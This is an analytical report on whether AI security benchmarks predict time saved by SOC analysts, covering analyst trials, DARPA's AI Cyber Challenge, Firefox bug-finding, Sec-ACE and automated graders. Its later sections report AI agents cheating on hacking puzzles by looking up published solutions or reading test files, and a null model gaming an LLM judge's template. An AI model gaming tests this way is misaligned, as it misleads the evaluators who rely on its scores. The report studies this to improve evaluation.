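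The lower ratio at the top could mean that AI helps weaker teams more, or that more beginners entered without AI. Random assignment would have separated these explanations. In Hack The Box's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, but strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them. Over two years, the median time at which teams solved challenges fell from 26 hours into the contest to 13.8, but the challenges and competitors changed too.

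### Felt and measured speed

People are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them, so asking analysts, though easier, is a poor substitute for timing them. Novices in Microsoft's study thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only 5 minutes longer than they did. Part of the gap may arise because many people in the control group gave up, while Copilot users may have been estimating how long equally good work would have taken them without help.

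The best-known example comes from software development. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach reports that they believed they had been 20% faster. Unlike Microsoft's novices, they were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

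The study shows that user satisfaction is poor evidence of saved time, but it covered developers using tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slows SOC analysts today. METR (2026), in a later write-up of a usage survey, calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence but a flawed one, because respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, using 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger.

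Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the comparison difficult. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Other developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

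A trial in a SOC could run into both problems. Analysts who depend on a tool may refuse to join a control group, and when an analyst starts three investigations at once, it isn't obvious how much time each one took. Giving everyone the same tasks, as Microsoft did, prevents people from holding tasks back but doesn't make them more willing to work without AI.

### Trials against the other two criteria

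Timing analysts is the most direct test of real-world savings. Software can grade their answers, as it did in Microsoft's trials, but the test can never be fully automated because people have to do the work again for every new tool.

Paying analysts to take part can be inexpensive. Bono paid most analysts between $35 and $85 depending on their speed and accuracy, with an average of about $45, or roughly $7,600 for 167 people. Recruiting participants, building a realistic environment and keeping AI away from the control group add to the cost. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial outside security, researchers supplied laptops and phones and blocked known AI tools on the control group's devices. Participants attended four-hour sessions five days a week for eight weeks.

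Trials also use few tasks. A trial with many participants can reliably show that a tool helped with four tasks from two simulated attacks, but not that it would help with a fifth. And most trials compare AI with no AI, while a SOC manager often has to choose between two models. Comparing two models takes a separate group of analysts for each. The groups would also have to be larger, because two good models probably differ less than AI and no AI do.

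By the time results appear, the models are often old.

| Security trial or experiment | AI that participants used | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Security Copilot with GPT-4 | Microsoft |
| Wan and colleagues | Llama 3 405B | Meta |
| Basque and colleagues | GPT-4o by default | University researchers |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Dropzone AI's 2025 tool | The alliance and Dropzone AI |
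| Bono | Microsoft's phishing agent, before general release | Microsoft |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Models up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | UK AI Security Institute |

None of these studies used a model from 2026, and the people who used the newest named models were practicing attacks, not defense. Their results can't be used to estimate what current models would save a SOC.

In all three studies of defenders in the table, a company tested its own product and reported large gains. Meta had the opposite incentive, because a finding that Llama barely helped hackers made the model look safer to release. The studies also differ in tasks and models, so the sponsors' interests may not explain the pattern. An independent trial with SOC analysts would help show whether they do.

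RAND's trial shows how quickly results can go out of date. It ended in January 2026, and RAND published it in late May. Almost nobody in the trial finished the harder exercises, even with eight hours and a chatbot. In June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, a coding agent using models available by April, had solved each exercise in under an hour. It needed little guidance and cost less than $20 in total.

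The retest was far cheaper than the trial and much more current, which is a strong argument for automated tests. But it measured what an agent could do almost alone, so a SOC would still not know how long its analysts would spend checking an agent's work.

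## Whether higher scores save defenders time

The time an AI system saves depends on how often its answers are right and how long they take to check.

Suppose an alert takes T minutes to investigate by hand. With an AI system, the analyst spends c minutes checking each answer, and a share a of the answers are right. If checking catches every wrong answer, and the analyst then investigates from the beginning, the average time per alert is c + (1 − a)T. Therefore:

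Time saved per alert = T − [c + (1 − a)T] = aT − c

For an alert that takes ten minutes by hand:

| Share of answers right | Minutes to check each answer | Average minutes with AI | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 34% | 3 | 9.6 | 0.4 |

When 80% of its answers are right, the system halves the work if checking takes three minutes and saves nothing if it takes eight. Raising accuracy by ten percentage points saves one minute, as does cutting the checking time by one minute. The last row uses an accuracy of 34%, the top score on CyberSOCEval's malware questions in 2025. A model that did as well on real alerts would save barely more time than its answers take to check.

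A higher score saves time only if the answers don't become harder to check. A stronger model might write longer reports, or be right about cases that are hard to verify. But it might also cite the exact log entries behind each conclusion, which would make checking faster.

Analysts don't catch every error, though. Let d be the share of wrong answers they catch, and L the minutes of later work that each missed error causes. Then:

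Time saved per alert = aT − c − (1 − a)(1 − d)(L − T)

The last term contains L − T because an analyst who misses an error also skips the ten minutes of investigating again. Suppose 80% of answers are right, checking takes three minutes and analysts catch three quarters of the errors. Analysts then accept a wrong answer on one alert in 20. If each of those causes 110 minutes of extra work, the five-minute saving disappears. A missed break-in at the freight company's billing system would cause far more work than that.

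This version penalizes the AI system too heavily because it assumes that analysts make no mistakes without it. In Bono's phishing trial, the control group also missed some attacks, so only the additional errors made with the tool should count against it.

### Speeding up one stage

Responding to an attack has several stages, and most benchmarks test only one or two. If a stage takes a share p of the total time and a tool makes it s times as fast, the total falls by:

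p × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose the freight company spends ten hours dealing with an attack, including three hours investigating it. A tool that halves the investigation time saves an hour and a half, or 15% of the total. Even an instant investigation would save only 30%, because the company would still have to disconnect machines, change passwords and repair the upload software.

Speeding up one stage can also create work for the next. Suppose a software team finds 20 flaws a week and has the staff to repair 25. If an AI system raises the number found to 100, the team will repair 25 and its backlog will grow by 75 each week. A benchmark for finding flaws would show a fivefold improvement, but the number of repairs would rise by only a quarter.

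### The DARPA competition

The US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for them. On average, they took 45 minutes to submit a patch.

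DARPA misleadingly compares its figure of about $152 per task with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Slides by program manager Carney in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* show that $152 is the cost per success, and that a success could be a patch, an input that triggers a flaw, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes for only 72 different flaws.

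Several teams scored on the same flaws, which explains some of the difference, and single systems finding the same flaw repeatedly may explain more. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final, reports that one system produced over 1,200 inputs that triggered a single flaw before crashing.

The cost per repair was much higher than $152. The winner, Team Atlanta, used 87% of its $85,000 computing budget and 59% of its $50,000 in model credits, or about $103,000 in total. Its correct bundles included 34 patches, so each patch cost about $3,000. That could still be good value, but that figure excludes the time people would have to spend checking the patches.

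In a study by Zhang and colleagues, checking AI-written patches by hand took two person-weeks. Two simpler AI agents had tried to patch the 63 planted flaws, which cost $341 in model fees. Two reviewers then examined the patches, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. At 40 hours a week and $60 an hour, their review would cost $4,800, about 14 times as much as the models.

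The agents' patches passed the automatic tests in 110 cases, so the review took about 44 minutes per case. The finalists' systems took almost the same time to submit a patch. Maintainers who know the code might review patches faster than the researchers did, but checking would still be a large part of the work.

Accuracy matters more when patches take this long to check. Zhang and colleagues found that 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 31.7% for Theori, which came third. If each patch takes 44 minutes to check, a maintainer would spend 53 minutes checking patches for every correct one from Team Atlanta and 139 minutes for every correct one from Theori. The real difference would probably be smaller, because Theori's incorrect patches came in bursts on one or two challenges and a maintainer could have dismissed many of them together.

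The competition's scoring was an unusual attempt to reward what helps developers. A patch earned up to six points and an input that triggered a vulnerability up to two, and both values fell over time, reaching half at the deadline. But a team that got half its submissions wrong on a challenge lost only 6% of its points for that challenge. The organizers kept the penalty mild to encourage experiments, which is reasonable in a research competition, but it makes the ranking a poor measure of the burden on reviewers.

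The teams were worse at patching flaws than at finding them, especially real flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws found, which is more than DARPA counted just after the final, and 12 of them patched. According to Carney's slides, the teams patched none of the six real flaws they had found in C programs. Zhang and colleagues call patch quality "the practical bottleneck", and bad patches caused seven of the eight bundle failures.

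The ranking also depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than the second-place team, mostly because its closest competitors' systems stopped working partway through the 143 hours. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Defenders need reliable systems, so it is fair to reward reliability, but a short benchmark that restarts the agent for every item would not measure this kind of reliability.

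### Windows and Firefox

Companies now use similar systems on their own products. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialized agents running on several models. Some agents look for flaws, others debate whether each finding is real, and a third group tries to build an input that triggers the flaw. In May 2026, Microsoft announced that MDASH had helped its researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical.

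The last step saves time because an engineer can confirm a flaw much faster by running an input that triggers it than by reasoning through the code. Microsoft describes a finding without such proof as just another entry in a triage backlog. The system does more computing to reduce c in the formula.

Microsoft also ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components. It found 96% of the 28 flaws that people had reported in one component over five years, and all seven in the other. This test is a better guide to usefulness than most public benchmarks, because each flaw was serious enough for Microsoft's security response team to confirm. Microsoft says these results do not by themselves predict how many future flaws the system will find. They also don't measure how many hours it saves, which depends on how many wrong or trivial findings engineers have to examine.

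MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, which was the highest score at the time. By August, the security company TrendAI reported a score about 12 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5%. TrendAI credits the system around the model, and about 30% of its proofs used no language model, so the score is weak evidence of any one model's ability.

Firefox is the best-documented case of what happens after AI finds software flaws. Mozilla, the browser's maker, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search its code. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the model found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security problems in April 2026. The previous record was 76, set in March. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* reports that more than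 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported another 81 flaws, which OpenAI sent to Mozilla with suggested fixes. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort fixing security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026).

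AI has therefore increased the time Mozilla spends on security, and the browser is probably safer as a result. The time per fix may well have fallen, since Mozilla made 5.6 times as many fixes in April as in March, while the share of effort rose only 2.7-fold. But the two figures cover different periods, and April may have been exceptional, so combining them wouldn't give a reliable estimate.

The case shows that the first criterion is ambiguous. "Efficiency gains" could mean the same work in fewer hours or more work in the same hours. An AI system that sorts alerts could reduce hours, because the number of alerts doesn't depend on the system. One that finds flaws is more likely to increase the amount of work done, so it probably wouldn't let a manager reduce staff.

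Counts of fixes can also mislead. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group memory flaws it found itself under a single public ID number and now publishes a separate advisory for each. This change would have raised the number of advisories even if the number of flaws had not risen. They warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

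### Whether repair has become the bottleneck

Other large projects are also under pressure to repair flaws and release updates faster. Google's Chrome team fixed a record 429 flaws in June, according to 何's report. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that Chrome uses Gemini models to find, triage and patch flaws, and has sped up its updates. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, switched to updates every two weeks, and Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) links the change to faster discovery of flaws.

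These changes are consistent with repair and release having become the slowest stages, but they don't prove it. The clearest sign of a bottleneck would be a backlog, and none of these reports includes the number of confirmed flaws waiting for a fix. Mozilla seems to have avoided a large backlog in the spring by assigning more people, which a small volunteer project might not be able to do.

Hurried repairs have risks too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the volume of flaws found by AI could lead to more outages if companies handle it badly. A faulty fix that takes a service down is an uncaught error with a very large L. Firefox's head, Ajit Varma, is more optimistic, because AI is letting engineers repair flaws before attackers can use them.

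The work of checking a model's output often falls on someone other than the person who runs the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that a plausible but wrong bug report takes little effort to produce but a long time to answer. Someone who sends 50 such reports to an open-source project may feel very productive, while the maintainers lose time answering them. A study that timed only the people using the tool would not count that lost time.

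The Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, says in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that most AI-written bug reports to open-source projects in 2025 were probably worthless, but that those from 2026 usually describe a real bug. They still often get the severity wrong, so maintainers have to judge for themselves which bugs to fix first.

Cooperation can also reduce the time spent checking reports. When Anthropic reported flaws to Mozilla earlier in the year, Mozilla explained how it triaged them and helped Anthropic submit only the kinds of test cases Mozilla wanted. Such help can save time without any improvement in the model, so it would not have changed any benchmark score.

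### Whether one ranking predicts another

A SOC manager can rarely find a benchmark for the exact job they want a model to do. Any well-made security benchmark is enough if models that are good at one security task are also good at others. Otherwise, the manager needs a separate score for each job.

Sec-ACE, a benchmark that the networking company Cisco released in December 2026, tests 28 models on 1,294 challenges covering four kinds of work (Yang and Karbasi, 2026). Two are attacks: capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and break-ins to live systems. The other two are investigations of past intrusions and repairs to real open-source projects. The source for the top scores is a Russian news report, *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026).

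| Kind of work | Size | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF puzzles | 850 puzzles | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Break-ins to live systems | 229 systems | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigation | 37 scenarios with 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repair | 178 vulnerabilities | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

No model came first in everything. Antipov concludes that good results in automated attacks don't guarantee similar success in investigations. This may be true, but the results are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because many of the models that did best in investigations never attempted the attacks.

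Ten of the 28 models have no attack scores, in most cases because their providers don't allow offensive tasks. Yang and Karbasi report that these ten hold seven of the eight best scores for investigation. If models without attack scores were no better than the rest, about three of them would be in the top eight, and the chance of seven or more would be about 1 in 1,400. (Models from the same company are likely to have similar scores, so the true chance is somewhat higher.)

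A plausible explanation is that providers restrict their most capable models most tightly. Without those restrictions, the same models might have led the attack rankings too. The missing scores would then hide the models that are good at both attack and defense. 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026), another Taiwanese report, also notes that refusals directly affect the results, which run to November 10. A better test would compare the rankings of the 18 models that have both scores, then add restricted models through the special access that some providers give security researchers.

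Comparing investigation with repair avoids this problem because both are defensive tasks. A different model leads each task, but both models are from the same company, and either lead could be due to luck if the scores are close.

According to Antipov, even the best models scored only 64.3% on questions about threat hunting in Windows telemetry, well below the top score for investigation as a whole. The lower figure is more relevant to a SOC that mostly hunts for threats on Windows computers.

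Price did not predict performance well. The average cost per CTF puzzle ranged from $0.06 to $3.84 across models, and the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the puzzles, more than any of the three most expensive models. Sec-ACE records how long each agent works, but not the analyst's time.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of security benchmarks from Alias Robotics and reports that models scored 70% to 89% on knowledge tests but only 20% to 50% on practical ones. That gap alone doesn't show that knowledge tests rank models wrongly, but the paper also gives scores for individual models, including four with results on both kinds of test.

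| Model | Average of four knowledge tests | Cybench puzzles | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias0 | 78.8% | 14% | 30% |
| alias1 | 77.0% | 31% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 10% | Not reported |

The models' ranking on the simulated networks is the exact reverse of their ranking on knowledge. With only three models, this would happen by chance one time in six, so it isn't evidence that knowledge is harmful. The spread of the scores is more informative. The four models' knowledge scores are within seven percentage points of each other, but the best model solved three times as many Cybench puzzles as the worst. A buyer who saw only the knowledge scores would think the models were nearly interchangeable.

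One reason for caution is that Alias Robotics made two of the four models. Another is that the practical tests mostly involve breaking into systems, so they provide little evidence about investigating attacks. The ranking might also change with different software around the models. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that matching a model with the right software changed results by up to 2.6 times in contests where agents attack and defend at once.

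### How to validate a benchmark

To meet the first criterion, a benchmark needs predictive validity, which means its scores predict a result outside the test, here the time defenders save. A perfect match between two rankings would only show that one test predicts another.

The most direct way to check whether higher scores save defenders time is to compare the benchmark scores of several models with the time each model saves in the same workplace. Suppose a security operations center (SOC) has access to five models. Its software randomly assigns each new alert to one of the models or to none, and analysts don't know which model they are working with. The SOC records how long an analyst takes to reach the correct conclusion, including the time spent checking the model's answer and redoing the work when that answer is wrong. Reviewers later examine a sample of closed alerts for errors that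 the analysts missed.

Models with different scores have to be tested in the same workplace because analysts, tools and alerts differ so much between organizations. If one SOC tested a high-scoring model and another tested a low-scoring one, a difference in how long the work took could easily be due to one having more experienced staff. A trial that compares one tool with no AI can't validate a benchmark, however well it is run, because it measures the time saved at only one benchmark score.

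Testing whether higher scores save defenders time requires several models, because a few models could rank in the same order on benchmark score and time saved by chance. The probability of a chance match is one in six with three models, one in 24 with four and one in 120 with five.

How much time each benchmark point saves matters more to a buyer than how the models rank. If a score equaled the share of alerts a model got right, and checking took equally long for every model, the formula implies that ten more points would save one minute on a ten-minute alert. If the SOC finds that they save only half a minute, the benchmark is a weaker guide than its scores suggest. It is still useful, because half a minute on each of 4,500 daily alerts adds up to 37.5 hours a day. If ten points save nothing, the manager should choose the cheapest model.

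None of the analyst trials made this comparison. Participants in RAND's trial could choose among several models, but the results don't show which helped most. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues wrote in 2025 that directly linking benchmark scores to the demands of real security work remained an open challenge. The newer benchmarks have more realistic tasks, which makes such a link more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

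Results from ordinary use can't replace a controlled comparison of how useful two models are. In Firefox, for example, Claude Mythos Preview found 271 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber found 81, but the two searches weren't equivalent. Mozilla had already fixed the 271 flaws in April, so GPT-6 Cyber was probably searching code with many of the easier flaws gone. The two companies may also have spent very different amounts on computing.

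A large SOC could run the comparison more easily than a university, because it already has the alerts and analysts, and its ticketing software records when each case opens and closes. It would mainly need a way to assign models at random and to separate working time from waiting time. At first, the results would apply only to that SOC's mix of alerts, and new models would soon replace the five it tested. But if the benchmark predicted time savings in several workplaces and across two or three generations of models, managers would have good reason to trust its scores for models that nobody had timed yet.

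## Whether a program can grade defensive work correctly

Comparing benchmark scores with the time that models save is useful only if the grader marked the answers correctly. The second criterion, fully automated evaluation, rules out human graders but sets no limit on how often the grading software may be wrong.

### The cost of human graders

Automation matters because AI companies release new models every few weeks and agents need several runs per task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can reach very different conclusions on the same task across runs, and recommends reporting the worst result and the spread as well as the average.

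Suppose a benchmark has 100 investigations and each new model attempts every one five times, producing 500 answers. If an expert paid $60 an hour takes 15 minutes to grade each answer, grading one model takes 125 hours and costs $7,500. With a new model every two weeks, grading costs $195,000 a year and is too much work for one expert. An LLM judge that reads 50,000 tokens per answer at $5 per million tokens can grade all 500 for $125. A program that compares answers with a key costs almost nothing to run.

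Human graders also disagree. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of open-source projects to review patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches in the set that the projects had already accepted. They rated about 85% of these as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was over minor changes.

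### What each kind of grader can check

| Grader | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whether the model picked the listed options or gave the listed label | A second defensible answer, or a lucky guess |
| Matching log entries | Whether the agent found the malicious events on a list | Malicious events missing from the list, and whether the agent understood the attack |
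| Running a detection rule on recorded attacks | How many attack records and harmless records the rule returns | Variants of the attack that nobody recorded, and false alarms in another company's logs |
| Running tests on a patch | Whether the known attack fails and the tested functions still work | Other ways to exploit the same flaw, and damage to untested functions |
| LLM judge | Free text such as an incident report, and the steps an agent took | Evidence deep in a long record, and mistakes the judge would make itself |

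Every grader in the table except the LLM judge needs people to decide the right answer, or how to test for it, in advance. CrowdStrike objects that this makes benchmarks "retrospective and often binary", while defenders face new attacks and ambiguous evidence. The objection is strongest for attack methods nobody has seen before. But attackers also reuse old methods, and a test built on last year's attacks still helps measure defense against those.

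Sometimes experts can't agree on an answer key. Deason and colleagues tried to include a CyberSOCEval task in which models would extract the attackers, programs and flaws from a threat report and map how they were related. They had trouble settling on a standard vocabulary, and the correct map for a given report was partly a matter of opinion. Software could have compared two maps instantly, but there was no agreed map to grade against.

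Of the four benchmarks SentinelLABS reviewed, only ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSecEval 3 use language models to judge answers. SentinelLABS describes CyberSOCEval as using Llama models to write questions "before shifting to algorithmic scoring", and CTIBench as comparing each answer with an expert one. Its claim that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models is therefore wrong. It later says, more carefully, that every benchmark it reviewed uses language models either to write questions or to score answers.

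Experts can correct a badly written question once, before anyone takes the test, but a judge can make a new mistake on every answer.

SentinelLABS has better support for its warning that developers can tune a model to score well with a judge whose instructions are public. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case from outside security. A "null model", which gives the same answer to every question, achieved an 86.5% win rate on a popular benchmark by exploiting the LLM judge's template.

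### The CyberSOCEval bug

Scoring by algorithm removes the judge's opinions, but the scoring code can still contain errors. Deason and colleagues published CyberSOCEval on September 15, 2025. A Microsoft group that evaluates AI for security then reported a bug in the benchmark's malware exam. Deason and colleagues fixed it and updated the results in October, and the range of scores rose from 15%–28% to 23%–34%.

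They thank the Microsoft group but don't describe the bug. The program may have marked correct answers as wrong or given the models faulty material.

The bottom of the range rose by eight percentage points, or about 49 of the 609 questions. A 95% confidence interval for a score of 28% on that many questions extends only about 3.6 points either way. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not for errors in the code, so the original results looked more certain than they were. Rerunning the exam would not have helped, because a program usually produces the same errors each time it runs.

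The benchmark was open source, which let another company find the bug within weeks. However, SentinelLABS's review still gives the uncorrected malware scores, "in the teens to high-20s".

Developers can catch some of these errors before publication by grading answers whose marks they already know. The answer key should score 100%, random guesses should score close to the rate expected by chance, and the program should give a few dozen real answers the same marks as a person does.

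### Patches that pass the tests

Automated grading seems most convincing for software repair, because the grader can check whether an attack still works on the patched program. BountyBench also checks that the code's own tests pass and that its servers and databases still run. Building such a grader takes a lot of human work. For each flaw, Zhang and colleagues had to install the system, reproduce the flaw from a written report and build a working attack.

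Several groups have re-examined patches that passed automatic checks. Zhang and colleagues spent two weeks reviewing AI-written patches for DARPA's planted flaws, and *CodeMechanic* (2026) includes a similar review of patches from an automated repair tool. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for a different attack on the same flaw after each patch blocked the original one. METR's maintainers judged AI-written patches for ordinary software faults from SWE-bench Verified.

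| Review | Patches that passed | Result of the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 110 | 46 were wrong (42%) |
| *CodeMechanic* | 51 | 34 worked at least as a stopgap, and 17 matched the developers' own repair |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Patches for 101 known flaws | A different attack succeeded in 41% of runs |
| METR | 265 | Maintainers would reject roughly half, after allowing for their own inconsistency |

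These figures measure different failings, so averaging them would be meaningless. One patch in the DARPA study stopped a crash in image software but gave some pixels the wrong colors. Another tightened the security of a program that reads XML files but left out a critical setting. METR's maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which is a nuisance for the project but doesn't leave it open to attack. The AI agents in METR's study had only one try, whereas a human developer could usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

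Fixes written by people have similar gaps. Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 weaknesses in official fixes that the projects' developers later corrected, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. A benchmark that treats the official fix as perfect will therefore accept some patches that leave the software vulnerable.

A failed test is better evidence that a patch is wrong than a passed test is that it is right. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 faults, and found a valid patch for only one of those faults. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes the same imbalance in security, where a patch can pass every replayed attack while the flaw is still reachable another way. But OpenAI warns that tests from real projects often check for one specific change and may reject other valid solutions. People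 had screened SWE-bench Verified for such tests, which may be why METR found so few wrongly rejected patches.

Automatic grading can rank models in the wrong order because the share of passing patches that are wrong differs between models. Suppose one model's patches pass for 60 of 100 flaws but 46% of those patches are wrong, while another's pass for 55 and 20% are wrong. The first model has about 32 correct patches and the second has 44, but the automatic score ranks the first higher. If the share of wrong patches were the same for every model, scores would be too high but the ranking would still be right.

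More thorough automatic checks help. One team in DARPA's final had no incorrect patches, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering that included five minutes of random testing after each repair. The team may also have happened to patch easier flaws. Iranmanesh and colleagues made their agent block each new attack they found, then tested the final patches with attacks the agent had never seen. The patches blocked 84.7% of these attacks, compared with 78.1% for an agent that repaired each flaw in one pass.

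*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) checks for the opposite problem, a patch that breaks something. It runs the original and patched programs on harmless inputs, where a correct patch should preserve the intended behavior. This could catch errors like the wrong colors in the image software.

The grader also has to detect when a test didn't run. If the patched program fails to start, an attack on it will fail too, and a grader that doesn't check whether the program started could count that as a successful repair. Iranmanesh and colleagues label such runs inconclusive. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends keeping a log of every test, so that evaluators can tell skipped tests from passed ones.

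Many real repairs can't be graded by running them. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) covers backporting, or adapting a security fix to an older version of the software. Only 45 of its 634 cases (7%) had everything needed to grade a patch by running it, including software that could be rebuilt, a working test and a working attack. For the best tool on those 45 cases, comparing patches with the official fix gave nearly the same results as running them. Each method accepted 36 patches, and their results differed on two. Comparison may therefore be good enough for backporting, where an official fix already exists, but it can't be used for a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

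### Elastic's blind judge

Much defensive work ends in a written conclusion, which can't be checked by running it. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs and detecting attacks, has a detailed method for grading such work. Its software loads a working installation of Elastic's product with alerts, telemetry and threat reports from a made-up intrusion. Each model then controls the same agent, with the same tools, instructions and data, so differences in the results should come from the model.

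The agent receives 21 requests, three for each of seven kinds of work, such as analyzing alerts, hunting for threats and writing detection rules. In each set of three, one request is clear, one is phrased as a busy analyst might put it, and one is vague or slightly misleading. For example, the vague request about alerts is to say whether "noise" on a server is a real threat or a false positive. With more than two dozen models, a full run produces over 500 conversations.

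Elastic's software records every tool the agent used and what each tool returned. It then replaces the models' names with labels such as "Model A" and removes other clues to their identity. The judge, which can be a language model or a person, sees the labels and records and scores each answer from 1 to 10 for its quality and for the choice of tools.

The record matters because an agent can write that a malware-scanning service flagged a file without ever contacting the service, and the sentence would look the same if it had. Elastic gives such an answer at most 6 points, even if it is right. This conflicts with the SOC-bench principle that only the outcome should count, but Elastic has a good reason: the intrusion in its scenario is real, so an agent that called everything malicious would often be right. The cap may be too high, since an unsupported guess could still outscore a clumsy but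 genuine investigation that earned 5.

Hiding the models' names stops the judge from favoring a well-known brand, but the judge might still give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own.

The scenario's main piece of evidence is the digital fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus products flag on purpose. Using this file instead of real malware is safe and gives the same verdict every time. But the file is famous, so a well-informed model could recognize the fingerprint and correctly call the file harmless, which Elastic's answer key would mark wrong.

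Elastic avoids relying on a judge's opinion where it can. When a model writes an automated workflow, the software runs it and records whether it finishes, although a workflow can finish without doing what the analyst wanted. Another test has models translate 52 detection rules from a competitor's format. A full translation earns 1 point, a partial one 0.5 and a miss 0, and Elastic converts the total to a score out of 10. A model with 30 full and 12 partial translations would score 36/52 × 10, or about 6.9. Someone still has to decide what counts as partial. Running the old and new rules on the same logs would check the translations more directly.

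Elastic found that the ranking of models changed with the kind of work, which is a reason not to choose a model by its overall average. Elastic doesn't report how often its judge agrees with security experts, so it's hard to know how far to trust the scores.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used models to judge whether agents had really carried out an attack before getting the answer in 1,435 attempts at hacking puzzles. The judges came from two companies to reduce the risk of bias toward models from the same family. Security researchers then rechecked 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts. They agreed on 93.5% of the attempts labeled genuine and 86.7% of those labeled unsupported. Agreement was good, but an error rate of 6% to 13% is larger than many gaps between leading models.

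### Passing without doing the work

A grader that checks only the final answer will pass an agent that found the answer somewhere instead of working it out. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles from Cybench and gave the agents internet access. They counted a pass as cheating if the agent had searched for a published solution or looked for the answer in the test's files and settings.

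| Instruction to the agent | Passes | Passes with cheating | Average share of puzzles solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about cheating | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Solve the puzzle legitimately | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| Detailed list of banned actions, with automatic failure | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

(The middle row covers only 21 models, because one model mostly stopped without attempting the puzzles.)

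With no instruction about cheating, the models passed an average of 41.5% of the puzzles but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The ranking was also misleading, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 puzzles, but Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 8 without cheating and GPT-5.5 solved 15.

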